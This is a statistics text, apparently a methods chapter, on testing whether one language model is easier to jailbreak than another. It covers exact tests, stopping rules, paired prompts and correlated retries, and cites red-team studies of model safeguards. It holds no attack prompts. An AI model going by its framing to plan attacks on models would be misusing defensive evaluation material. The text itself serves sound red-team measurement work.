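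The proof also shows that the choice of test statistic hardly matters, because with the total fixed, the difference in success rates, the odds ratio and any other statistic depend only on the number of successes against model A. Ding and Dasgupta conclude that the randomisation test has exactly the same form as Fisher's test.

### Models that answer at random

Yates's argument doesn't apply directly to most language models, because their output is partly random. The same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so its outcome isn't fixed in advance.

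The test remains exact under the slightly different null hypothesis that each attack has the same success probability on both models, even if that probability varies from attack to attack. If attack *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ on either model, the probability of any particular list of twenty outcomes is the product of *p*ᵢ for the attacks that succeeded and 1 − *p*ᵢ for those that failed. This product is the same whichever attacks the computer sent to model A, so all 184,756 divisions are still equally likely once the outcomes are known.

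The design doesn't strictly fix the total here, because repeating the same attacks could produce three or six successes. But given the twenty outcomes that occurred, the successes divide between the models according to the hypergeometric distribution, so the overall false-positive rate is again at most 5%.

The computer must divide the attacks between the models before the attacks begin. If the red team sends more attacks to whichever model has been failing, some divisions become more likely than others, and the ordinary Fisher's test is no longer exact. *A burn-in(g) question* describes a conditional test that extends Fisher's to clinical trials with this kind of allocation.

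### Equal averages with different weak points

Two models can have the same jailbreak rate over a set of attacks but be vulnerable to different ones. Ding (2017), in *A Paradox from Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, calls the hypothesis of no difference for any individual "Fisher's null" and the hypothesis of no average difference "Neyman's null". The random division justifies Fisher's test only for Fisher's null.

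The table below shows three sets of twenty attacks, where each attack's outcome depends only on which model it targets. In each set, ten attacks would work on model A and ten on model B, so attacks have a 50% success rate against each model.

| Weak points | Work on both | Work only on A | Work only on B | Work on neither | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.3% |
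| Partly different | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.002% |
| Opposite | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the weak points are opposite, the total number of successes depends on how the attacks are divided. If the computer happens to send model A seven of the attacks that work on it, B receives the other three, along with seven of the attacks that work on B. Each model then has seven successes. Another division might give each model four. The two success counts are always equal, so the test never shows a difference, and the total can be any even number from 0 to 20.

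Ding and Dasgupta credit John Copas with an early analysis of this problem. In 1973 Copas separated the average effect of a treatment from a "differential effect", the share of individuals whose outcome depends on the treatment. For models with opposite weak points, the average effect is zero and the differential effect is 100%. Ding and Dasgupta prefer to measure how much the effect varies between individuals, because Copas's measure is also 100% when every individual responds in the same way.

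Their simulations include a population of 200 with the "partly different" proportions. If we divide it into two groups of 100, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points for the difference in success rates, compared with 7.1 points if no outcome depended on the group. According to the formula, whenever the averages are equal, different weak points make the observed difference vary less than Fisher's test assumes. The test is therefore more conservative for such models in large samples, although the proof by random division no longer guarantees the 5% limit in small samples.

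Chiba (2016) warns in *A Note on Exact Tests and Confidence Intervals for Two-by-Two Contingency Tables* that rejecting the hypothesis of no difference for any individual does not imply rejecting the hypothesis of equal averages. Strictly, a significant result shows only that at least one attack works better on one model than on the other. For a red team, a non-significant result is probably more misleading, because two models with completely different weak points can have the same jailbreak rate. The team could discover those differences only by trying the same attacks on both models.

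The two hypotheses coincide if the models can differ in only one direction. For example, model B might be model A with a filter that can only block responses. No attack then works on B but not on A, so the averages can be equal only if every attack has the same result on both. Pearson and Merrington (1948), in *2X2 Tables*, studied the power of Fisher's test in this situation. Some of their individuals would respond to either treatment, some only to the improved one and some to neither. The null hypothesis was that no individual would respond only to the improved treatment.

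Suppose eight of the twenty attacks would work on model A, and the filter would block all twenty on model B. The result is significant only if the computer sends at least five of those eight to A, which happens 32% of the time. The power was 37% in the binomial design with true success probabilities of 40% and zero.

### How large the difference could be for these attacks

The set of attacks also limits how different the models can be. In the running example, at most fourteen of the twenty attacks could work on model A: the four that did and the ten that the team sent to B. None of the attacks on B succeeded, so over the whole set, A's success rate could be at most 70 percentage points higher than B's. It could also be up to 30 points lower. The melded interval given earlier extends to 74 points, which is possible for a larger population of attacks but not for these twenty.

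Chiba makes the same objection to the interval from Barnard's test. If three of five participants respond in one group and one of five in the other, the effect for these ten people must lie between −30 and 70 percentage points, but Barnard's interval runs from about −30.5 to 87. Fisher's one-sided p-value for this table is 0.262 and Barnard's is 0.172. Chiba recommends Fisher's test for small randomised trials in which researchers care about the average effect but have no test designed for it.

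### Ludbrook's objection

Many researchers would say that randomly dividing the attacks between the two models fixes only one set of totals. Ludbrook (2013), in *Analysing 2 × 2 contingency tables*, says that in the most common biomedical design, researchers take whatever sample is convenient and randomly divide it into groups of set sizes. The number of successes still depends on the result of the study, so Ludbrook calls the table "singly conditioned" and reserves Fisher's test for the rare "doubly conditioned" design, which fixes both sets of totals. Ludbrook considers both Fisher's test and Pearson's chi-squared test inappropriate for biomedical research, but a survey of five physiology or pharmacology journals in the same paper found Fisher's test used three times as often as Pearson's.

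Yates analysed the same design and concluded that both sets of totals are fixed. Ludbrook doesn't count the number of successes as fixed, because it could change if the treatments have different effects. Yates does, because a different division between the treatments would not change it if they have the same effect. Yates's reasoning is the relevant one for the test's validity, since a p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis that the treatments have the same effect.

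Ludbrook's classification matters more when the null hypothesis is false. To calculate power or estimate the size of a difference, the red team needs to know how the total would change, which Fisher's null hypothesis doesn't specify.

Ludbrook recommends testing the odds ratio or the difference in success rates with an exact permutation method. If this means reassigning the twenty observed outcomes to the two models in every possible way, each reassignment has four successes in total. The proof by Ding and Dasgupta then applies, and the two-sided p-value in the running example is again 0.087. Getting a different p-value would require including tables with other totals, and the random division alone can't justify including them.

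Barnard's criterion for choosing between the two statistical models also supports Yates's position here. According to Choi and colleagues, Barnard thought the two-binomial model correct if there are two underlying populations, each with its own constant success probability, and the hypergeometric model correct otherwise. Twenty hand-picked attacks of varying strength are not samples from two such populations.

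### Stopping parallel campaigns after a set number of successes

A red team can also fix both totals by deciding when to stop. It starts ten campaigns on each model at the same time, where a campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker that ends when an attempt succeeds. The team stops the remaining campaigns once a set number, say five, have succeeded across both models. The table then counts campaigns instead of attempts, with ten per model and, across both models, five successes and fifteen failures.

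Choi and colleagues give this kind of study as an example of one where both totals are fixed. Industrial testing uses this design too. *On a Generalization of Wilcoxon's Rank Sum Test for Censored Data* (Sobel, 1966) analyses an experiment in which engineers start testing two kinds of component together and stop after a set number of failures.

If the models are equally easy to jailbreak, each of the twenty campaigns is equally likely to succeed first. The probability that it is one of the ten on model A is 10/20. Nine of the nineteen remaining campaigns are then on A, so the probability that the next success is also on A is 9/19. Continuing to five successes gives

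10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 × 6/16 = 0.016

which is Fisher's one-sided p-value for five successes against none.

With this design, the team can choose a total that allows a significant result and keep testing until it reaches that total, even if it doesn't know how often attacks will succeed. *Event-driven planning of two-armed trials with a binary endpoint* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty in clinical trials, where researchers normally need to know the probability of an event to calculate the sample size.

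The number of successes at which the team stops affects the test's power. Suppose that, at any moment, a campaign still running on model A is five times as likely to succeed as one on model B. If the team stops after five successes, all five must be on A for a significant result, which happens 32% of the time. If it stops after ten, at least eight must be on A, which happens 55% of the time. But if it waits for all twenty campaigns to succeed, the test can't detect a difference, because the table will always show ten successes for each model.

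A team that only needs a decision can often finish early. Sobel describes "curtailed" tests, which end as soon as further results can't change the conclusion. When the set number of successes is five, the comparison can't be significant once there has been a success against each model. If the models have equal jailbreak rates, this rule ends the comparison after an average of 2.8 successes instead of five.

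The result compares how quickly the models are jailbroken, not their jailbreak rates after a set number of attempts. One model might fail early or not at all, while another resists for longer but fails more often in the end. The overall success rate of 5 in 20 is uninformative because the team chose it. Five successes in the first hour and five in a month would produce the same table, so the report should state how long the campaigns ran and how many attempts they made.

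### Conditions for parallel campaigns

The calculation assumes that, if the models are equal, every campaign has the same chance of being among the first to succeed. This requires the campaigns to start together and proceed at the same pace, with no dropouts.

- **Same start.** A campaign that begins a day early has an extra day in which to succeed. Sobel distinguishes the basic design from one in which components enter the test at different times, which needs another method.
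- **Same pace.** Suppose the attackers on model A make twice as many attempts per hour, and each attempt has the same small chance of success on both models. With a set number of five, the false-positive rate rises from 3.3% to about 8.6%.
- **No dropouts.** If model B's provider suspends three of its ten attackers before anyone succeeds, the first five successes all fall on A with probability 4.1%. The red team would report a one-sided p-value of 1.6% if it still counted ten campaigns on B.

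The team must also stop at exactly the set number of successes. If the campaigns take turns in rounds, the fifth and sixth successes may come in the same round, leaving six in the table. To prevent this, the team can randomly order the campaigns within each round and stop immediately after the fifth success.

Stopping at a set time instead would leave the number of successes to chance, as Sobel points out. The team must also fix the number of campaigns. If it keeps making new attempts until it reaches a set number of successes, the number of attempts is left to chance.

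## Stopping after a set number of successes

In inverse sampling, an experimenter keeps making attempts until a set number succeed. Statisticians use it mostly for rare events. The main reason, according to Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake in *2×2 Table*, is that researchers who fix the group sizes in advance may observe no events in one or both groups.

Stopping after a set number of successes, known as inverse sampling, goes back at least to 1945, when J. B. S. Haldane analysed counts of a rare type of red blood cell. Heimann, Von Tress and Gasparini (2014), in *Exact and Asymptotic Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates*, review the later work. In a survey of leprosy in India, inverse sampling made data collection cheaper than conventional sampling but gave a less precise estimate. A study of chromosome damage concluded that inverse sampling could reduce the sample by 24%.

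Fisher's test compares the final table with others that have the same number of attempts on each model. A rule that stops at a set number of successes makes some of those tables impossible and changes the probabilities of others, so the right calculation depends on the rule.

### Three successes on each model

Suppose the red team attacks each model until it has three successes. Model A needs 5 attempts and model B needs 20. Fisher's test compares this result with tables such as four successes on A and two on B, which can't occur under this rule because each model always ends with three successes and only the number of attempts varies.

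Let *s* be the set number of successes per model and *r* the success probability that the models share under the null hypothesis. If the last success on A comes on attempt *n*, the other *s* − 1 successes can fall anywhere among the first *n* − 1 attempts. The probability of this is

C(*n* − 1, *s* − 1) × *r*ˢ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ˢ

The same formula applies to B. If the two models take *N* attempts in total, multiplying their probabilities gives a factor of *r*²ˢ × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻²ˢ, which is the same however the attempts divide between the models. We can therefore remove *r* by conditioning on *N*, just as Fisher's test removes it by conditioning on the total number of successes. The probability that A took *n* of the *N* attempts is

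C(*n* − 1, *s* − 1) × C(*N* − *n* − 1, *s* − 1) / C(*N* − 1, 2*s* − 1)

In the example, *N* is 25 and the denominator is 42,504. Model A could have reached three successes in three, four or five attempts, which account for 210, 570 and 1,026 of the possibilities. These add up to 1,806, so the one-sided p-value is 1,806/42,504, or 0.042. Fisher's one-sided test on the final table gives 0.070.

Ordinary software can calculate the correct p-value. The red team removes the last success of the model that took longer, which leaves 3 successes in 5 attempts on A and 2 in 19 on B, and runs Fisher's one-sided test. This works because A's results in order, followed by B's, form a list of 25 that must end with a success. If the models are equal, the other five successes are equally likely to be anywhere among the first 24 results. Model A needs five attempts or fewer if at least three of those five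 successes are among the first five results, and Fisher's test calculates the probability of that.

Fisher's one-sided test on the full table is always too cautious under this rule, because it treats a success that had to happen as if it could have been a failure. But the two-sided p-value from software can be too small. The correct two-sided p-value is twice 0.042, or 0.085, because either model could have been the one that reached the set number of successes in fewer attempts. R and SciPy report 0.070 for the full table because they count no tables in the opposite direction, where none is as improbable as the observed one.

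If the team stops at the first success on each model, the one-sided p-value is *n*/(*N* − 1), where *n* is the number of attempts on the model jailbroken in fewer attempts and *N* is the total for both models. For first jailbreaks at attempts 2 and 30, it is 2/31, or 0.065, compared with 0.123 from Fisher's test on the full table. For a one-sided p-value of 5% or less, the more resistant model must take more than 19 times as many attempts to jailbreak as the other.

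The stopping rule also inflates the measured attack success rates. If attacks succeed 10% of the time and the team stops at the first success, successes divided by attempts averages 26%, because an early success produces a very high rate. When the set number is at least two, removing the final successful attempt from each model's record corrects this. In the example, the estimates fall from 60% to 2/4, or 50%, for model A and from 15% to 2/19, or 11%, for model B. *Notes on conditional confidence limits under inverse sampling* (Lui, 1995) covers the corresponding confidence intervals.

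This design can require many attempts. At the highest and lowest rates in the prompt-injection competition, 8.5% and 0.5%, three successes would take an average of 35 attempts on one model and 600 on the other, with a power of roughly 90%. When the number of attempts is fixed instead, Fisher's test reaches 80% power with about 220 attempts in total. If no attack can break one of the models, the team will never reach three successes on it and testing will not end.

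### Six successes across both models

A team can avoid getting stuck on a resistant model by setting one target number of successes for both models combined. Suppose the team alternates between them, starting with A, and stops at the sixth success overall.

The last attempt is again a success by construction. If the models are equal, the five earlier successes are equally likely to be anywhere among the earlier attempts, so the team should remove the last attempt and run Fisher's test on the rest. The correction can go in either direction:

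| Final result | Last success | Result without it | One-sided p-value, full table | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5/12, B 1/12 | B | A 5/12, B 0/11 | 0.077 | 0.024 |
| A 5/12, B 1/11 | A | A 4/11, B 1/11 | 0.095 | 0.155 |

The final results are almost the same, but the corrected p-values are very different. In the top row, no attack on model B succeeded until the one that ended the experiment. In the bottom row, B had already been jailbroken, and the team got one of A's five successes only because it kept testing until it had one more success.

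Over many comparisons, these errors roughly cancel. Suppose jailbreaks are very rare and all six are of model A, which gives a one-sided Fisher p-value of about 1/64. If the last jailbreak is of A, the chance that the other five are too is 1/32. If the last is of B, the chance that all six are of A is zero. The average of these two chances is 1/64, but the team knows which model was jailbroken last, so it has no reason to report the average.

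The correction is unnecessary if a coin toss assigns each attempt to a model. Heimann and colleagues prove that Fisher's test on the full table is then valid, even though the experiment stops at a set number of successes. If the models are equal, every way of matching the assignments to the results is equally likely, including the last attempt, just as when a fixed set of attacks is divided at random. With strict alternation, by contrast, the number of attempts determines which model gets the last one.

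Heimann and colleagues also offer a simpler test for the coin-toss design. If the models are equal, each success is equally likely to come from either, so the number on model A has a binomial distribution. For five successes on A and one on B, the one-sided p-value is 7/64, or 0.109. The test ignores the failures, but Heimann and colleagues show that this loses little power when successes are rare. The team can also work out before starting which splits will be significant. At the two-sided 5% level, it needs at least six successes for any split to be significant.

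Heimann and colleagues' example is a planned trial of an antibiotic injection during cataract surgery, where about 0.1% of patients get a serious eye infection. To detect a reduction to 0.05% with 90% power, the trial would need 94 infections and more than 100,000 patients. The sponsor wanted interim checks, so they give a rule for checking the results after every infection. The trial stops early if the final result would still be significant at least 80% of the time even if the remaining infections occurred as though the antibiotic had no effect. To allow for these checks, the final one-sided significance threshold falls from 2.5% to 2%, but the required number of infections is still 94.

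### Trying each prompt until it succeeds

Red teams often retry a prompt until it works or they reach a cap. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on each model, up to ten times each. On model A, four prompts succeed, on the 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 6th tries, and the other six fail all ten times. On model B, every prompt fails all ten times.

If the team counts tries, it has 4 successes in 76 on A and none in 100 on B, and Fisher's test in R and SciPy gives a two-sided p-value of 0.033. But A has fewer tries only because the team stopped trying a prompt once it succeeded, and repeated tries of one prompt may not be independent. The team should count prompts instead. The design fixed the number of prompts at ten per model, and each prompt either succeeded within ten tries or didn't. The result is 4 in 10 against 0 in 10, as in the running example. Fisher's p-value is 0.087 and Boschloo's is 0.042. The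 tests that Fay and Hunsberger recommend for two binomials all apply without changes.

The team is then comparing the probability that a prompt succeeds within the cap, so the cap must be the same for both models. A well-chosen cap can make a small experiment much more informative. If every try has the same independent chance of success, rates of 8.5% and 0.5% per try become 83% and 10% with a cap of twenty. Fisher's test can detect that difference with more than 80% power using only ten prompts per model, although the experiment takes about 290 tries on average. The gain is smaller if some prompts never work. A very high cap can hide the difference. In the example above, a cap of 1,000 tries would lead to both models being jailbroken on more than 99% of prompts.

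The team could also compare how many tries each prompt took. That requires a method for waiting times that accounts for prompts that reached the cap without succeeding.

### Stopping when the p-value looks good

Under the rules above, the team decides in advance when to stop. It is more tempting to test the results after every few attempts and stop once the p-value is below 5%. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

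Fisher's test limits the false-positive rate to 5% for a single test, but a team that tests repeatedly has several chances of a false alarm. Suppose two equal models, A and B, are very rarely jailbroken, and the team alternates between them and runs Fisher's test after every success. Each success is then like a coin toss between A and B. Splits of 6–0, 8–1, 10–2, 12–3, 13–4 and 15–5 would all be significant. The probability of reaching at least one of them, in either direction, by the twentieth success is 10.7%, compared with 4.1% if the team tested only once, at the twentieth success. With no limit on the number of attempts, the team would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

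Early stopping makes results hard to interpret, but it can also be the responsible choice. Turner and colleagues discuss SWEPIS, a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42 weeks. The investigators stopped it early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but it assumes that the investigators had fixed those group sizes in advance, which they had not.

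If a red team wants only a few interim checks, it can schedule them and divide the 5% between them. For example, it could test after ten and after twenty attempts per model, with a threshold of 2.5% each time. The chance of a false alarm at either check is then at most 5%. However, to stop after ten attempts on each model, the team would need six successes against none instead of five.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

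Turner and colleagues developed a test for two-by-two tables that remains valid no matter when or why the researcher stops collecting data. It replaces the p-value with an e-value, which can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the red team makes its attempts in pairs, one on each model. Before starting, it guesses the two success rates, say 40% for A and 10% for B. The average of the guesses is 25%. After each pair, the team divides the probability of the results under its guesses by their probability if both rates were 25%. If A is jailbroken and B isn't, this gives

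(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 1.92

| Model A | Model B | e-value for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 1.92 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.96 |
| Success | Success | 0.64 |
| Failure | Success | 0.32 |

Turner and colleagues prove that if the two models have the same success rate, whatever it is, the average e-value for a pair is at most 1. The team multiplies the e-values together as the pairs come in and declares a difference if the product reaches 20.

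The process resembles a gambler making a series of bets, starting with one dollar. If the models are equal, no bet is favourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one dollar. The chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is therefore at most one in twenty, so the false-positive rate stays at or below 5% under any stopping rule, as long as the team stops only between pairs.

In the running example, four pairs have an e-value of 1.92 and six have 0.96, so the product is 10.6. That is too low to declare a difference, but the team may keep testing even if it had planned to stop after ten pairs. If the next attack on A succeeds and the next one on B fails, the product rises to 20.4, and the team can declare that model A is easier to jailbreak.

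The test is valid even if the guesses are inaccurate, but the team has to make them before it sees the results they apply to. Poor guesses only make the product grow more slowly. A team that doesn't know which model is weaker can calculate a second product with the guesses reversed and average the two. In the running example, the average is only 5.3.

Turner and colleagues' standard version estimates both rates from the earlier pairs instead of using fixed guesses, and updates the estimates after each new pair. In their simulations, a researcher who stopped as soon as the product reached 20 needed about as many observations on average as Fisher's test would require in a planned study of the same power, though an unlucky researcher needed more. Correct advance information about the size of the difference lowered the average considerably.

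They also applied the method to SWEPIS. They didn't have the order of the births, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders. In every simulation, a test that used earlier estimates of the stillbirth rate and of the difference between the groups would have stopped the trial before the sixth stillbirth.

In 1947, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a sequential test for this problem that ignores pairs in which both attempts have the same result. With the same guesses as above, each pair in which only A is jailbroken multiplies the evidence by 1.71, so the running example gives 8.6 instead of 10.6. Turner and colleagues found that Wald's test does slightly worse than theirs for small differences and substantially worse for large ones.

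A red team can also multiply e-values from separate experiments, even if the result of one led the team to run the next. This is useful when the team retests the same two models every month. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) extends the approach to confidence intervals that remain valid under any stopping rule.

### Sending more attempts to the weaker-looking model

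Red teams tend to concentrate on whichever model seems easier to break. This creates a problem even if they fix the total number of attempts. Choi and colleagues note that the number of observations in each group usually gives no information about the success rates, but that it does when the allocation depends on earlier results.

A tiny experiment shows how this affects Fisher's test. The red team makes four attempts, starting with model A. After a success it attacks the same model again, and after a failure it switches to the other. Suppose two of the four attempts succeed. If the models are equal, the six possible orders of successes and failures are equally likely, and they lead to three possible tables:

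| Result | Orders that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A 2/3, B 0/1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| A 1/2, B 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| A 0/1, B 2/3 | 1 | 1/6 |

If A received three attempts and B received one, both successes must have been on A. Fisher's test gives this table a probability of 1/2. It gives the other 1/2 to the table with the same totals but one success on each model, which is impossible under this rule.

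*Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (Baas, Jacko and Villar, 2024) develops exact tests that take the allocation rule into account. A computer works through the experiment one attempt at a time and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching each final table. The test can condition on the total number of successes alone, as in the table above, or on the attempts per model as well. It can also be unconditional, like Barnard's test. An ordinary computer can do the calculations for experiments with up to about 1,000 observations.

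Baas, Jacko and Villar tried these tests on a design that assigns up to 90% of participants to the treatment that seems better. Conditioning on both sets of totals left too few possible tables, which often made the test less powerful than the alternatives. Conditioning only on the total number of successes usually gave the most power. Despite its reputation for being conservative, Fisher's test had a false-positive rate above 5% when both treatments had high success rates, so a red team is most at risk of a false positive when its attacks usually work on both models. Keeping the rate within 5% would require lowering the test's significance threshold to 4.4% with 240 participants and 4.3% with 960.

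The ARREST trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest combined early stopping with an allocation rule that depended on the results. It assigned patients in groups of 30, with more going to the treatment that had done better so far. After each group, the investigators calculated the probability that one treatment was superior, using uniform priors, and would stop if it was above 98.6%. Simulations that assumed 12% survival under either treatment had suggested that this threshold would keep the false-positive rate at 5%. Baas, Jacko and Villar calculate that the false-positive rate could reach about 8% if survival were higher, and that a threshold of about 99.2% would be needed to guarantee 5%. The trial stopped after its first 30 patients, when the probability was 98.61%, which would not have met the stricter threshold.

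ARREST also shows the limits of a common argument for Bayesian methods. The Bayesian probability that model A is more vulnerable depends only on the prior and the results, so a reader who accepts the prior doesn't need to know whether the team planned when to stop or stopped on impulse. For 3 successes in 5 attempts on A and 3 in 20 on B, uniform priors give 97.6% either way. But if the team declares a difference whenever the probability passes some threshold, its false-positive rate still depends on how often it checks, and it must account for this when choosing the threshold.

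The simplest solution is for the red team to concentrate on the weaker-looking model while searching for good attacks, then make a fixed number of new attempts on each model and apply the test only to those. If each attempt takes too much time or money to discard, the team can use e-values, which also allow the allocation to change between blocks. The number of attempts on each model in the next block can depend on the results of all earlier blocks, as long as the team sets it before the block begins.

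Whichever test the team uses, adaptive allocation can also bias the estimated success rates. If a model looks resistant early on by chance, the team stops attacking it, so no later attempts correct the low estimate. Researchers often neglect this problem. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of such designs in health research. Of the studies for which each measure was relevant, 23 of 32 calculated the false-positive rate, but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimates and only 5 of 12 checked whether confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

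## When attempts are not independent

Most of the calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of another. Fisher's test is usually too cautious when a design leaves the total number of successes free. Dependence between attempts can be a more serious problem, because it can make the test declare a difference in most comparisons of models with equal jailbreak rates.

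The direction of the error depends on which attempts are related. If the red team uses the same prompts on both models, the two success counts tend to rise and fall together, and Fisher's test becomes more conservative. If the team repeats a prompt on the same model, it counts nearly the same result many times, and the test produces too many false positives.

### The same prompts on both models

Suppose a red team tries the same 20 prompts once on each model. Eight succeed against model A and two succeed against model B, and both of those two also succeed against A.

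| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Fails on A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Fisher's test compares 8 in 20 with 2 in 20 and gives a p-value of 0.065, but it ignores that each prompt was tried on both models. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the models are equally easy to jailbreak, each of those prompts is like a coin toss between "works only on A" and "works only on B". All six worked only on A. Six tosses all land on the same side with probability 2/64, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.031.

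The other fourteen prompts had the same result on both models, so they are no evidence of which is weaker. The exact McNemar test therefore conditions on the number of prompts where the models' results differ, much as Fisher's test conditions on the total number of successes.

The success rates alone don't determine the result. With 8 successes in 20 against 2 in 20, Fisher's p-value is always 0.065, but McNemar's depends on how many successful prompts the models share:

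| Prompts that work on both | Only on A | Only on B | McNemar, exact | McNemar, mid-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |

If a report gives only the two success rates, readers can't run the right test. They need the number of prompts that worked only on A and the number that worked only on B.

If the running example used the same ten prompts on both models, four prompts worked only on A, and the exact paired test gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125, which is higher than Fisher's 0.087. The paired test can't reach the 5% level unless the models differ on at least six prompts, however many prompts the team tries.

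Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With 10 to 30 pairs, the average rate was 0.9% for the exact conditional version, 2.1% for the mid-P version and 2.5% for an unconditional version. The mid-P version doesn't guarantee a rate of 5% or less, but its rate stayed within 5% in every scenario. Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against ever reporting the exact conditional version. For the running example on shared prompts, the mid-P value is 0.063 and the unconditional p-value is about 0.053, so neither is significant at the 5% level.

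Testing both models on the same prompts increases power only if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the true jailbreak rates are 40% for model A and 10% for model B. With 20 separate prompts per model, Fisher's test has 49% power. With 20 shared prompts, the exact McNemar test has 58% power if every prompt that works on B also works on A, but 43% if the two models' results are unrelated.

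Fisher's test can even produce too many false positives on shared prompts if the prompts that work on one model tend to fail on the other. Suppose each of ten prompts works on exactly one of the two models, and each model is equally likely to be that one. A split of 8–2 or wider then occurs 10.9% of the time, and every such split is significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test. McNemar's test requires a split of 9–1 or wider, which occurs 2.1% of the time.

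Analyzing attempts as pairs can give a much smaller p-value. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of model safeguards, compares two versions of an attack on the same 100 prompts. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack's success rate fell from 52% to 28% between versions, with an exact McNemar p-value of 0.000003, which implies that 26 prompts worked only in the original version and 2 only in the other. Fisher's test on the same rates would give a p-value of about 0.001.

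Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations in which two models answer the same questions. They made the models' results positively correlated on average, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. With few questions, intervals based on the normal approximation or on resampling the data contained the true difference far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation, but consider a simpler one that ignores it to be a reasonable substitute.

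### Repeated tries at one prompt

Suppose a red team tries five prompts ten times each on models A and B, and each prompt either always works or always fails on a given model. Two of the prompts work on model A and none work on model B. If the team counts every try, it has 20 successes in 50 against 0 in 50, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 2 in ten million. If it counts each prompt once, it has 2 in 5 against 0 in 5, and the p-value is 0.44.

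Only the p-value of 0.44 is right. The other nine tries at each prompt were certain to have the same result as the first, so the team learned nothing from them about how the models respond to other prompts.

Counting repeated tries of the same prompt as independent can make most comparisons of models with equal jailbreak rates look significant. If each prompt, on either model, has a 20% chance of always working and otherwise never works, Fisher's test on the 100 tries has a false-positive rate of 66%. One working prompt on one model and none on the other is enough for a significant result, because 10 in 50 against 0 in 50 has a p-value of 0.001. Fisher's test on the ten prompts has a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

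Real prompts usually fall between these extremes and independence. Statisticians measure the dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which here is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same success probability, and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails.

Let *r* be the average success probability and *m* the number of tries per prompt. If the tries were independent, the variance of the number of successes at one prompt would be *m* × *r*(1 − *r*). Correlation adds ρ × *r*(1 − *r*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of tries, so the variance is

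*m* × *r*(1 − *r*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of tries by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tries that would estimate the success rate equally well. The table shows the effect on 50 tries, spread over five prompts:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect with ten tries per prompt | Effective number of tries out of 50 |
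|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

Even modest differences between prompts matter. If half of the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, ρ is 0.19. The design effect is then 2.7, so 50 tries give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

For coding tasks, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs. At those correlations, ten runs of one task give only as much information as 1.05 to 1.6 independent runs. Jailbreak prompts may be less consistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe prompts that had already jailbroken a model but worked in only five of ten further attempts, so a red team should estimate the correlation from its own data.

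Repeating the same prompts can't make up for having too few of them. As the number of tries per prompt grows, the effective number of independent tries per prompt approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between tries on the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, five prompts give no more information than ten independent tries, however often they are repeated. A team that can run 50 tries per model should use 50 different prompts once each if it wants to compare the models' overall success rates.

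Sampling the same prompt many times is useful for estimating how often a model will fail on a request that it usually refuses, which is what *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. The estimate describes that prompt, so it can't replace a sample of other prompts.

### Analysing by prompt

The simplest solution, as with prompts retried up to a cap, is to count each prompt once and apply Fisher's or Boschloo's test to the prompts. This discards information, because a prompt that succeeds once in ten tries counts as much as one that succeeds every time.

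A permutation test keeps that information. Suppose five prompts on model A succeed 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 times out of ten, and five different prompts on model B succeed 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 times. There are 252 ways to divide these ten counts into two sets of five. If the models are equal and the team assigned the prompts at random, every division is equally likely. Four are at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, so the p-value is 4/252, or 0.016.

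| Analysis of the same results | p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher's test on tries, 17/50 against 1/50 | 0.00003 |
| Fisher's test on prompts with any success, 5/5 against 1/5 | 0.048 |
| Permutation test on successes per prompt | 0.016 |

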